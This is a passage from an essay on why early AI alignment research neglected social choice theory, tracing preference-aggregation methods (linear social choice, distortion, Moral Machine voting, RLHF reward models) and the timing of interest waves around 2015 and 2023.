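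Parkes and Procaccia's approach would prevent this if Bob were the only user. They can require that the policy never choose an option when everyone currently prefers another, and at the start Bob prefers to be left alone. If he were already a believer, though, the same condition would make the AI keep feeding him conspiracy theories. With a million users the condition would rarely apply, because they would rarely all agree. The method would have been a reasonable place to start, though it doesn't solve the problem.

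It also had practical limits. Parkes and Procaccia assumed a small, fixed number of causes and few types of member, and they needed everyone's complete ranking. They left it to others to predict how members' opinions would change.

### Putting values on one scale

Other work from the period dealt with the contents of an objective. Conitzer, in *Social Choice for Moral AI*, describes a project, first published in 2015, on how society should trade off different harms. People might say, for instance, how many gallons of petrol do as much harm as one bag of landfill rubbish. Here are three people's answers, with the median of each column:

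| | Gallons of petrol per bag | Square metres of forest per gallon | Square metres of forest per bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Median | 2 | 200 | 300 |

The medians are inconsistent even though each voter's answers are consistent. If a bag is as bad as 2 gallons, and a gallon is as bad as clearing 200 square metres of forest, then a bag should be as bad as clearing 400 square metres, but the median is 300. Conitzer and his co-authors looked for consistent numbers as close as possible to everyone's answers. Measuring closeness by ratios gives 2, 200 and 400. Measuring it by differences can give a different answer if the unit changes from square metres to square centimetres.

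Anyone who writes a reward function with several terms has to choose exchange rates like these. The project was about environmental policy, but designers who want an AI to weigh several harms as the public would face the same problem.

Brandt and colleagues' short list of new applications includes an even closer case, in which several experts label the examples used to train a spam filter but want different things from it. In 2012 Reshef Meir and colleagues worked out which training methods give such experts no reason to mislabel. Five years later, the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments were in much the same position, except that nobody supposed they wanted different things. The list also includes choosing a holiday package for a family, an example Stanford's textbook chapter later used to introduce aggregation to students of alignment.

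### Too many options

These examples show that the field's tools weren't limited to elections and resource allocation. But some of them would still have failed on a modern AI system, because classical theorists typically assumed a short list of options that everyone ranks in full.

Social choice theorists knew about this limitation early. Endriss noted in his report on the 2006 workshop that known methods might not apply when there are very many options. Even a committee election can have this problem, since there are about 848 million ways to choose 10 members from 40 candidates.

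Chevaleyre and colleagues describe how the obvious remedy, splitting a big decision into small ones, can go wrong. A town of 100 voters is deciding whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Forty-nine want only the pool, 49 want only the court, and 2 want both. If they vote on each separately, both pass by 51 to 49, and the town builds both, which was the first choice of only two voters.

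A language model's possible answers are harder to handle, because they don't divide neatly into yes-or-no questions. Halpern and colleagues describe three kinds of generalisation that a reward model needs and a voting rule normally doesn't. The reward model has to score answers nobody has compared, deal with prompts nobody has tested, and represent users who never labelled anything.

In 2024 Luise Ge, Evi Micha and four colleagues introduced linear social choice to deal with this. They describe each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and each person's preferences by a list of weights, one per feature. A person's score for an answer is the weighted sum of its features, so the weights determine their opinion of every possible answer, including unwritten ones. The group's reward function must also be a weighted sum of the features.

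This makes an endless set of options manageable, but it rules out many ways of combining preferences. Suppose the features of answer c lie halfway between those of a and b. Its reward must also lie halfway, so c can never beat both. If half the users love a and hate b, and the other half feel the opposite, no reward of this form can rank c, the compromise, first.

Ge and her colleagues designed new rules to stop linear rewards from overturning unanimous preferences, and others have since worked on the training itself. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives an algorithm that violates unanimous preferences less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model does, and that handles partial rankings and Condorcet cycles. Hollender and Kraiczy changed the data instead, and proved that standard training with a linear reward respects unanimity if the two options in every compared pair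 differ by the same amount and these differences are spread evenly across all directions. They call this setting idealised, and collecting such data from real users would be hard.

Near-copies of the same answer can also change the winner in RLHF, a problem elections rarely have. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies share one answer's weight. Someone still has to choose how to measure closeness, and two answers that differ by the word "not" may be rated as very close.

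### Too little information

Voters usually rank all the candidates or at least name a favourite, whereas a labeller might see only two answers out of billions. The *Handbook* has a chapter on making decisions from incomplete preferences, so this mismatch was less new to the field than the number of options.

Social choice theorists use distortion to measure how much welfare can be lost when information is missing. Distortion is the best possible average welfare divided by the average welfare of the choice actually made, in the worst case consistent with the votes. Suppose 60% of people rate answer a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, while 40% rate a at 0 and b at 1. A majority prefers a, but its average is 0.12 while b's is 0.46, nearly four times as much, and nobody could tell this from the votes alone.

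Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues on how bad this can get when people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Let $\eta$ measure how sharply people's answers depend on the difference in value between two options. When $\eta$ is low, people who barely prefer one option choose it only slightly more than half the time, so their answers give some information about how strongly they feel. When $\eta$ is high, slight and strong preferences produce the same answer. For large $\eta$, the usual training method has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\eta$ if nothing keeps the model near its starting point. No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about $\eta/2$.

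Someone who wants to avoid making half the users miserable also needs to tell indifference from sharp disagreement, and can't do so by collecting more data of the same kind. According to the survey, two comparisons from each person are enough under mild conditions. A developer who knew why this mattered could collect them fairly cheaply.

### A trained policy instead of a winner

An election ends when the rule names a winner. In RLHF the reward model's ranking is only an intermediate step, because developers then train a policy on it. They usually penalise the policy for moving far from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained policy $\pi$ gives answer $y$ with probability

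$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

A theorem about which answer ranks first doesn't determine which answer users will see. Suppose the original model gives answer $a$ 90% of the time and $b$ 10% of the time, and the rewards are 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives $b$ about 23% of the time, so $a$ is still far more common despite its lower reward. With $\beta = 5$, it gives $b$ about 94% of the time.

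One way around this is to train without a reward model. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy against versions of itself, aiming for a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. For a fixed list of answers, the result is the von Neumann winner from work on duelling bandits. It also achieves the $\eta/2$ limit on distortion.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from what a policy does to people. People can't sensibly rank settings of a model's internal parameters, so the paper replaces these with a short list of numbers called the model's impact. For a model with parameters $\theta$ that repeatedly chooses between two options, it is

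$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right].$$

Here $z$ is a decision the model faces, $\alpha_z$ is the difference between the two options' features, and $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$ is the chance that the model picks the first option. If person $n$ has weights $\theta_n$, their gain over a model that tosses a coin is $\theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta)$.

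For example, suppose a model faces two yes-or-no questions equally often. Ann wants a yes to question 1 with strength 3 and a no to question 2 with strength 1. Ben wants a no to question 1 with strength 1 and a yes to question 2 with strength 2. A definite answer instead of a coin toss changes a person's welfare by a quarter of their strength of feeling, so the possible policies compare like this:

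| Who decides | Answers | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Yes, yes | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ann | Yes, no | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| Ben | No, yes | −1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ann or Ben, chosen at random | Either of the above | 0 on average | 0 on average |

Maximising the total lets each person win the question they care about more. But Ann can double her gain by falsely claiming to care about question 2 with strength 3, which changes the answer to no. Letting a randomly chosen person decide removes any reason to lie, but here it leaves both people worse off on average than maximising the total would if both were honest. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off for decades, and Wojtowicz and colleagues can use their results because the possible impacts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible.

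Researchers tried the method on people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language model answers and trolley problems. It assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. Whenever it adds up different people's strength of feeling, it also needs a common scale for them, as Harsanyi's theorem does.

An and Du review a less cautious approach, in which researchers train a neural network to act as the voting rule and penalize it during training for violating conditions like Arrow's. This suits large systems better than a rule worked out by hand. But a penalty only discourages violations, so the network may still break a condition in cases nobody tested.

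### Repair and diagnosis

Most of these repairs date from 2024 or later, which seems to support the excuse that social choice theory had nothing suitable to offer before 2016. That is a good excuse for not having fixed RLHF, but a much weaker one for not having noticed the problem, which required only the older theory. Condorcet's cycle was enough to show that three people's combined preferences may not form a ranking, and proving that a Bradley–Terry fit gives the Borda ranking takes a little calculus and no linear social choice.

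The forum writers who discussed CEV had even less reason to wait than researchers training reward models on sparse comparisons. They asked whether people could gain by lying to an AI, how a parliament of simulated selves should vote, and whether a majority could strip a minority of its influence. Computational social choice had already studied manipulation, voting rules and weighted votes, and that work applied directly to those questions.

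The explanation also gets wrong which field had to do the borrowing. Social choice theorists working on Dodgson's rule had less time to read about AI, but AI researchers could still read their work. People building recommender systems and search engines borrowed from Arrow and Kemeny without waiting for social choice theorists to write about those products.

### Two communities in the same subject

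Work on computational social choice was visible to AI researchers, not just to economists. Brandt and colleagues say that researchers in the field regularly published in major AI journals and at the main conferences on AI and multiagent systems. The papers by Ephrati and Rosenschein and by Parkes and Procaccia both appeared at the conference of the AI association that Eric Horvitz once led.

Early alignment researchers wrote mostly for mailing lists, forums and MIRI's own report series. None of the *Handbook*'s 36 contributors wrote any of the pre-2016 alignment proposals or agendas discussed above. The editors' list of new applications ranges from group travel to online labelling but doesn't include alignment. Each group could easily have found the other's work online, but neither had much reason to look for it.

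The separation lasted well after 2016. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who specialises in RLHF and reward models, admitted in a 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects, *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, that he "had no idea" there were entire subfields, such as social choice theory, devoted to some of the problems he cared about most. He found out in December 2023 at a workshop in Berkeley on social choice and AI safety, which he attended mainly because some scientists he wanted to talk to would be there.

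Lambert called social choice theory a subfield of economics, although computer scientists had been holding workshops on it for 17 years. He also noted that people regarded him as a leading figure in alignment, and he took his surprise at discovering the theory as a sign of how much the field was missing. He is only one person, and the forum posts about CEV show that others had known some of the theory long before. Still, the theory's shortcomings can hardly explain why Lambert didn't use it, since he didn't know it existed.

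His case also shows how little contact it took. Within about four months of the workshop, he had helped write a paper on using social choice theory in RLHF and was urging his readers to study the theory.

Social choice theorists developed more suitable theory once they turned to alignment, and some of them had also done the earlier work in computational social choice. Ariel Procaccia co-wrote the 2013 paper on changing preferences and co-edited the *Handbook*. He also co-wrote the 2024 paper on linear social choice, the 2026 survey and the 2026 paper on impact. He and his colleagues developed the missing tools after they had a definite training method to analyse. In 2010, they would have had much less to work with in CEV, because nobody had specified what the AI would measure or what it would choose between.

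The people around MIRI had narrower contact with the theory. In their arguments about aggregation, they mostly cited classic results, such as Arrow's from 1951, Harsanyi's from 1955 and Kalai and Schmeidler's from 1977. They had read some of the field's foundations but show little sign of having talked to the researchers working in it at the time.

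## When interest rose, and what the timing says about the causes

A number of social choice researchers began writing about the ethics of AI around 2016, and social choice became popular in alignment research around 2023. We can test the explanations for the earlier neglect against these dates, because each explanation implies that interest should have risen at a particular time.

Each possible cause of the neglect implies a different time for interest in social choice theory to rise. If alignment researchers neglected the theory because they pictured a single principal, interest should have risen once AI systems visibly served many people. If they neglected it because they worked with a single reward function, interest should have risen once developers learned rewards from many people. If specialists in social choice were too busy with other work, interest should have risen when they turned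 to alignment.

If researchers ignored social choice theory because they had postponed the question of whose values count, interest should have risen when the technical problem looked less remote, either because powerful AI seemed closer or because developers had got better at making AI do what one person wants. If they ignored it because expected utility theory made voting rules look unnecessary, interest should have risen when they had only people's comparisons and no utilities to add up.

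### Two grants in 2015

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

At least two of the team leaders worked on combining preferences. FLI recommended $275,000 for Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*) and $200,000 for Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke University (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*). Together, these amounts were just under 7% of the money.

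Conitzer proposed to "use and extend game theory and social choice theory" to weigh moral considerations against each other, such as a right to privacy against a promise. The proposal didn't mention weighing one person's views against another's. The same mathematics can be used for both, as Kenneth May's students showed when they chose whom to marry by, in effect, counting intelligence, looks and wealth as votes.

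Rossi's project was about groups of people and machines that make decisions together. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, warned that a system that only aggregates preferences may reach decisions that follow no ethical principles. They wanted to replace aggregation with a "fusion" of values, ethics and preferences, and they asked whether a system could treat its ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent.

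Suppose two passengers want their car to speed and the dummy agent objects. If each has one vote, the passengers win 2 to 1. If the dummy agent has a veto, the passengers can decide only what the principles leave open, and whoever wrote the principles holds most of the power. Greene and colleagues raised the question of how much power the dummy agent should have but did not settle it.

Rossi also took part in a 22-day series of talks and workshops at MIRI in May and June 2016. So at least one specialist in preference aggregation met people in MIRI's circle at the end of the period of neglect. The only workshop Kumar describes from the series was about transparency, which means making an AI system's internal workings understandable to people.

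### Letting models of people vote

The grant to Conitzer led to *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), a short paper mostly about game theory and machine learning. Only a few sentences discuss social choice, but they contain the idea that others took up. When people disagree about morality, an AI could learn a model of each person's moral values and decide by a vote among the models. Alternatively, it could use only the values that everyone shares, which is close to what Yudkowsky had wanted from CEV.

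They added that the result might be morally better than any individual, because one person's peculiar mistakes would cancel out. This works when people are usually right. If three people each judge a dilemma correctly 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but that drops to about 35% if each person is right only 40% of the time. Conitzer knew that people can also share a mistake, and said in an interview that Kumar quotes that the same tests a hundred years ago would have produced much more racist and sexist answers.

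Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a working system that makes ethical decisions by voting, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should sacrifice. They had 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

Their method first learns a model of each voter. It describes an option $x$ by 23 numbers, such as how many pregnant women or dogs would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Voter $i$ has a list of 23 weights, $\beta_i$, and prefers option $x$ to option $z$ with probability

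$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, much like the one in the Bradley–Terry model. The method then averages everyone's weights to get $\bar\beta$. When a car faces a real dilemma, it gives each option the score $\bar\beta \cdot x$ and picks the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues did the averaging in advance because a car that is about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models.

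The last step is nominally a vote, in which a voting rule picks the favourite of an imaginary electorate defined by the average weights. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never harms an option when a voter moves it up, puts the highest-scoring option first or ties it for first. In the example with 23 voters, the Borda rule and ranked pairs elected different candidates. Apart from ties, that can't happen here, because the averaging has already turned people's disagreements into random variation around a single score.

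The averaging is the real aggregation rule, and it amounts to Harsanyi's sum of utilities with equal weights. That requires a common scale, which here comes from how consistently people answer. Suppose two voters would each choose option a over option b 82% of the time, and a third would choose b 98% of the time. Their scores for a over b are 0.9, 0.9 and −2, which average slightly less than zero, so the system picks b. Yet two of the three prefer a, and a voter picked at random would choose a 55% of the time. The third voter outweighs the other two by answering more consistently, and it isn't obvious that this is a good reason to give someone more influence.

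On 3,000 test dilemmas, the system, which averages the models of individual voters, agreed with the Borda winner estimated from those models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little, but not that the individual models were accurate. Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't test that in the same way, because nobody knew what the real voters would have chosen together.

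Their simulations give some reason to worry that the real voters answered too few questions. With simpler options, described by 10 numbers, the learned models found the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. The real voters had given about 14 answers each, fewer than the number of weights the method had to estimate per voter. Some of the same researchers later worked with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. There, many voters answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices correctly about 90% of the time.

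Noothigattu and colleagues also criticised a parallel project on kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Rachel Freedman, Conitzer and others had asked 289 people to choose between eight types of patient, fitted a score to each type, and used the scores to break ties between equally good sets of swaps. The critics objected that such scores describe how often people choose one patient over another. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young one is worth nine times as much. The same objection applies to reading an RLHF reward as a measure of how much people care.

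Two other works from these years were about alignment itself. Baum's paper on standing, measurement and aggregation went online in September 2017, but the journal didn't assign it to an issue until March 2020. In 2018 Mahendra Prasad published a chapter on social choice and value alignment in a book on AI safety. He argued that because people disagree about ethics, alignment needs a theory of how to combine their views, and he reviewed what Condorcet, Arrow and Sen had proved about doing so.

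None of this changed the field much at the time. Perry (2017), writing for FLI that December, described value alignment as primarily a conversation between technical AI researchers that had largely ignored deep social and political questions.

### Why RLHF didn't start the second wave

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues also trained a single reward model on comparisons from several contractors. Their method closely resembles the Moral Machine system. The main difference is that Noothigattu and colleagues modeled each voter before combining the models, while Christiano and colleagues pooled the answers from the start. Neither group discussed the other's line of work.

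Social choice researchers continued this work. Conitzer cites a 2019 paper by Anson Kahng, Procaccia and others that named the approach "virtual democracy", because models of the voters vote in their place. In 2020 Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Procaccia asked which conditions from social choice theory a method for learning from pairwise comparisons can satisfy, which is very nearly the question RLHF raises. Their paper appeared at the same machine learning conference that year as one Christiano co-wrote on training language models to summarise text from human feedback.

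Critch's neglect scores for computational social choice fell only modestly between 2015 and 2020, which is consistent with this account. Alignment researchers didn't take up the subject in large numbers until about three years later.

Alignment research probably ignored social choice theory for so long partly because people mostly agreed about the early tasks. Halpern and colleagues note that methods with a single reward have worked well where the people judging the answers largely agree. People largely agreed when judging backflips, but they often disagree about a chatbot's answers on religion or politics.

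RLHF was also one research method among many at first. It later became the main way for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to adjust their language models, a change that Conitzer and colleagues still called recent in 2024. In 2018, a social choice theorist looking for an important problem could reasonably have picked driverless cars instead.

Conitzer's own examples shifted to language models late. When he taught at a school on computational social choice in 2023, he worked through kidney exchanges and environmental trade-offs. In the abstract of a January 2024 talk, Conitzer (2024) described how developers fine-tune models such as GPT-4, and asked which humans get to provide the feedback and how to weigh conflicting feedback.

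### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Just over a year later, from 6 to 8 December 2023, Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday held a workshop, SC4AI'23, in Berkeley. The workshop's *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2023* lists 27 names, including Prasad, Nathan Lambert, and Anca Dragan, who had co-written the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, whose model has a single human. Abhilash Mishra had already posted a paper applying Arrow's theorem to RLHF that October, so the workshop didn't start the second wave by itself.

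The 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues came out of the workshop, and nine of its 12 authors were on the workshop's list. They wrote that there had "not yet been much work" connecting computational social choice to the alignment of modern AI, 18 years after the first COMSOC workshop. The four papers they list as recent work on social choice methods for RLHF all date from 2024.

Besides a better voting rule, they wanted developers to consider whom to ask, and suggested borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies that represent a whole population. Developers also need a form of question that is natural to answer, reveals something about what people value, and produces data they can train on. People could easily sort a model's answers into alphabetical order, for example, and a developer could train on the result, but it would reveal nothing about their values. Written comments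 would reveal a lot, but were hard to train on with the methods of the time.

In Constitutional AI, a model learns from feedback that another model gives by following written principles. The same issue arises one step earlier, when somebody writes the principles. The method's developers chose theirs, in their own words, "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

The workshop *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2025* (SC4AI'25) followed the Berkeley meeting in May 2025, at a multiagent systems conference in Detroit. Another workshop took place in Paris in February 2026, where the IASEAI programme included a talk on using social choice to represent different viewpoints in language models' answers.

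By June 2026 there was enough work for Halpern and colleagues to write a survey with 145 references. Sorting them by year gives a rough measure of when interest rose:

| Year of publication | References |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 28 |
| 2016–2019 | 8 |
| 2020–2022 | 19 |
| 2023 | 14 |
| 2024 | 26 |
| 2025 | 31 |
| 2026 (to June) | 19 |

More than 60% of the references date from 2023 or later. The counts for earlier years overstate interest in social choice, because many of the references from those years are general papers on language models. Of the 25 from 2017 to 2022, only about six concern how to combine different people's preferences or views.

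The count has biases in the other direction too. A survey of recent work tends to cite recent papers, so a similar survey written in 2019 would have favoured papers from 2018. Some of the dates are also late. Baum's paper and the eight research areas of Taylor et al. are listed under 2020, but they were available online in 2017 and 2016 respectively. The survey also omits the Moral Machine system, although Procaccia co-wrote both. The jump after 2022 is probably too big for these problems to explain, but the exact numbers aren't very reliable.

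### Comparing the predictions with the dates

The record fits the explanations as follows:

| What should have raised interest | First wave (2015–2018) | Second wave (from 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| AI visibly serves many people | Partly | Yes |
| Developers learn rewards from many people | No | Yes |
| Social choice researchers change subject | Yes | Yes |
| The technical problem looks less remote | Partly | Yes |
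| Researchers have comparisons but no utilities | Partly | Yes |

The second wave of interest fits every explanation, so the first is more useful for choosing between them. FLI made its grants in 2015, two years before Christiano and colleagues published their RLHF method, so RLHF can't have caused the grants. Researchers did have in mind systems that affect many people. Driverless cars were mostly still a prospect, but kidney exchanges already used algorithms to decide who received which kidney.

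The prediction about changing subject fits both waves, but partly because it is close to circular. A social choice researcher writing about alignment is part of the rise in interest, so something else must explain that rise. Funding is an obvious candidate for the first wave, since Greene and colleagues and Conitzer's 2017 paper both acknowledge FLI funding. But Rossi and Conitzer had to propose their projects before they could receive funding, so they were already interested. Noothigattu and colleagues thank other funders and don't mention FLI.

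The evidence on remoteness is odd, because worry about powerful AI helped to pay for research by Conitzer, who didn't share much of it. FLI launched its programme while Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Musk were warning about powerful AI, and Conitzer received some of the money. He told an interviewer that machines wiping out humanity weren't a real threat for the time being, and that AI as flexible as a person was still far off. He wanted AI systems to handle the moral choices that people face every day.

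If postponement had been the main cause of the neglect, we might also expect the people who postponed the question to return to it. Nobody who wrote the CEV proposals or MIRI's 2014 agenda appears on the Berkeley list. This is weak evidence, because others could have taken up the question for them, and some who postponed it may have thought the technical problem was still as far from solved as ever.

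The first wave also offers limited support for the prediction about expected utility theory. Moral Machine supplied only comparisons, which should have made voting rules more attractive. Noothigattu and colleagues turned to voting theory, but their method converted the comparisons into utilities and averaged those.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) suggest that researchers also turn to social choice partly because people persistently disagree about morality and no moral theory is generally accepted. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who searched Google Scholar.) That may well explain the approach's appeal, but it can't explain why interest rose when it did, because people disagreed just as persistently in 2004.

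### Causes that changed together

Several possible causes of the second wave came within about two years. Chatbots reached the public, the leading companies settled on RLHF, powerful AI came to seem much closer, and far more people and money went into alignment. With two waves and at least five possible causes, we can't tell from the dates alone how much each one contributed.

The field's growth is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year and one uses social choice theory. If the field grows to 2,000 papers a year and 20 use it, the count has risen twentyfold even though researchers are no more interested than before. A proper test would measure the share of alignment papers that use social choice theory each year, but the survey's references don't show how many alignment papers were published in total.

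Dates are more useful for showing that a cause wasn't enough on its own, and the best evidence comes from 2017 to 2022, when developers were already learning rewards from several people but the large wave of interest hadn't come. Ordinary research delay is a poor explanation for such a long wait, because Conitzer went from a grant to a published proposal in about two years, Noothigattu and colleagues built their system within a year of that, and Lambert helped write the position paper within months of the workshop. So the invention of RLHF wasn't enough to cause the wave, though its adoption by the big companies may have mattered a great deal.

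Having many users wasn't enough to interest alignment researchers in social choice theory. Recommender systems served enormous numbers of people long before ChatGPT, and Pennock and colleagues had applied Arrow's theorem to them in 2000. Alignment researchers could have followed that lead at any time in the next two decades. They may have needed a widely used system that they regarded as their own problem, and they didn't really have one before chatbots.
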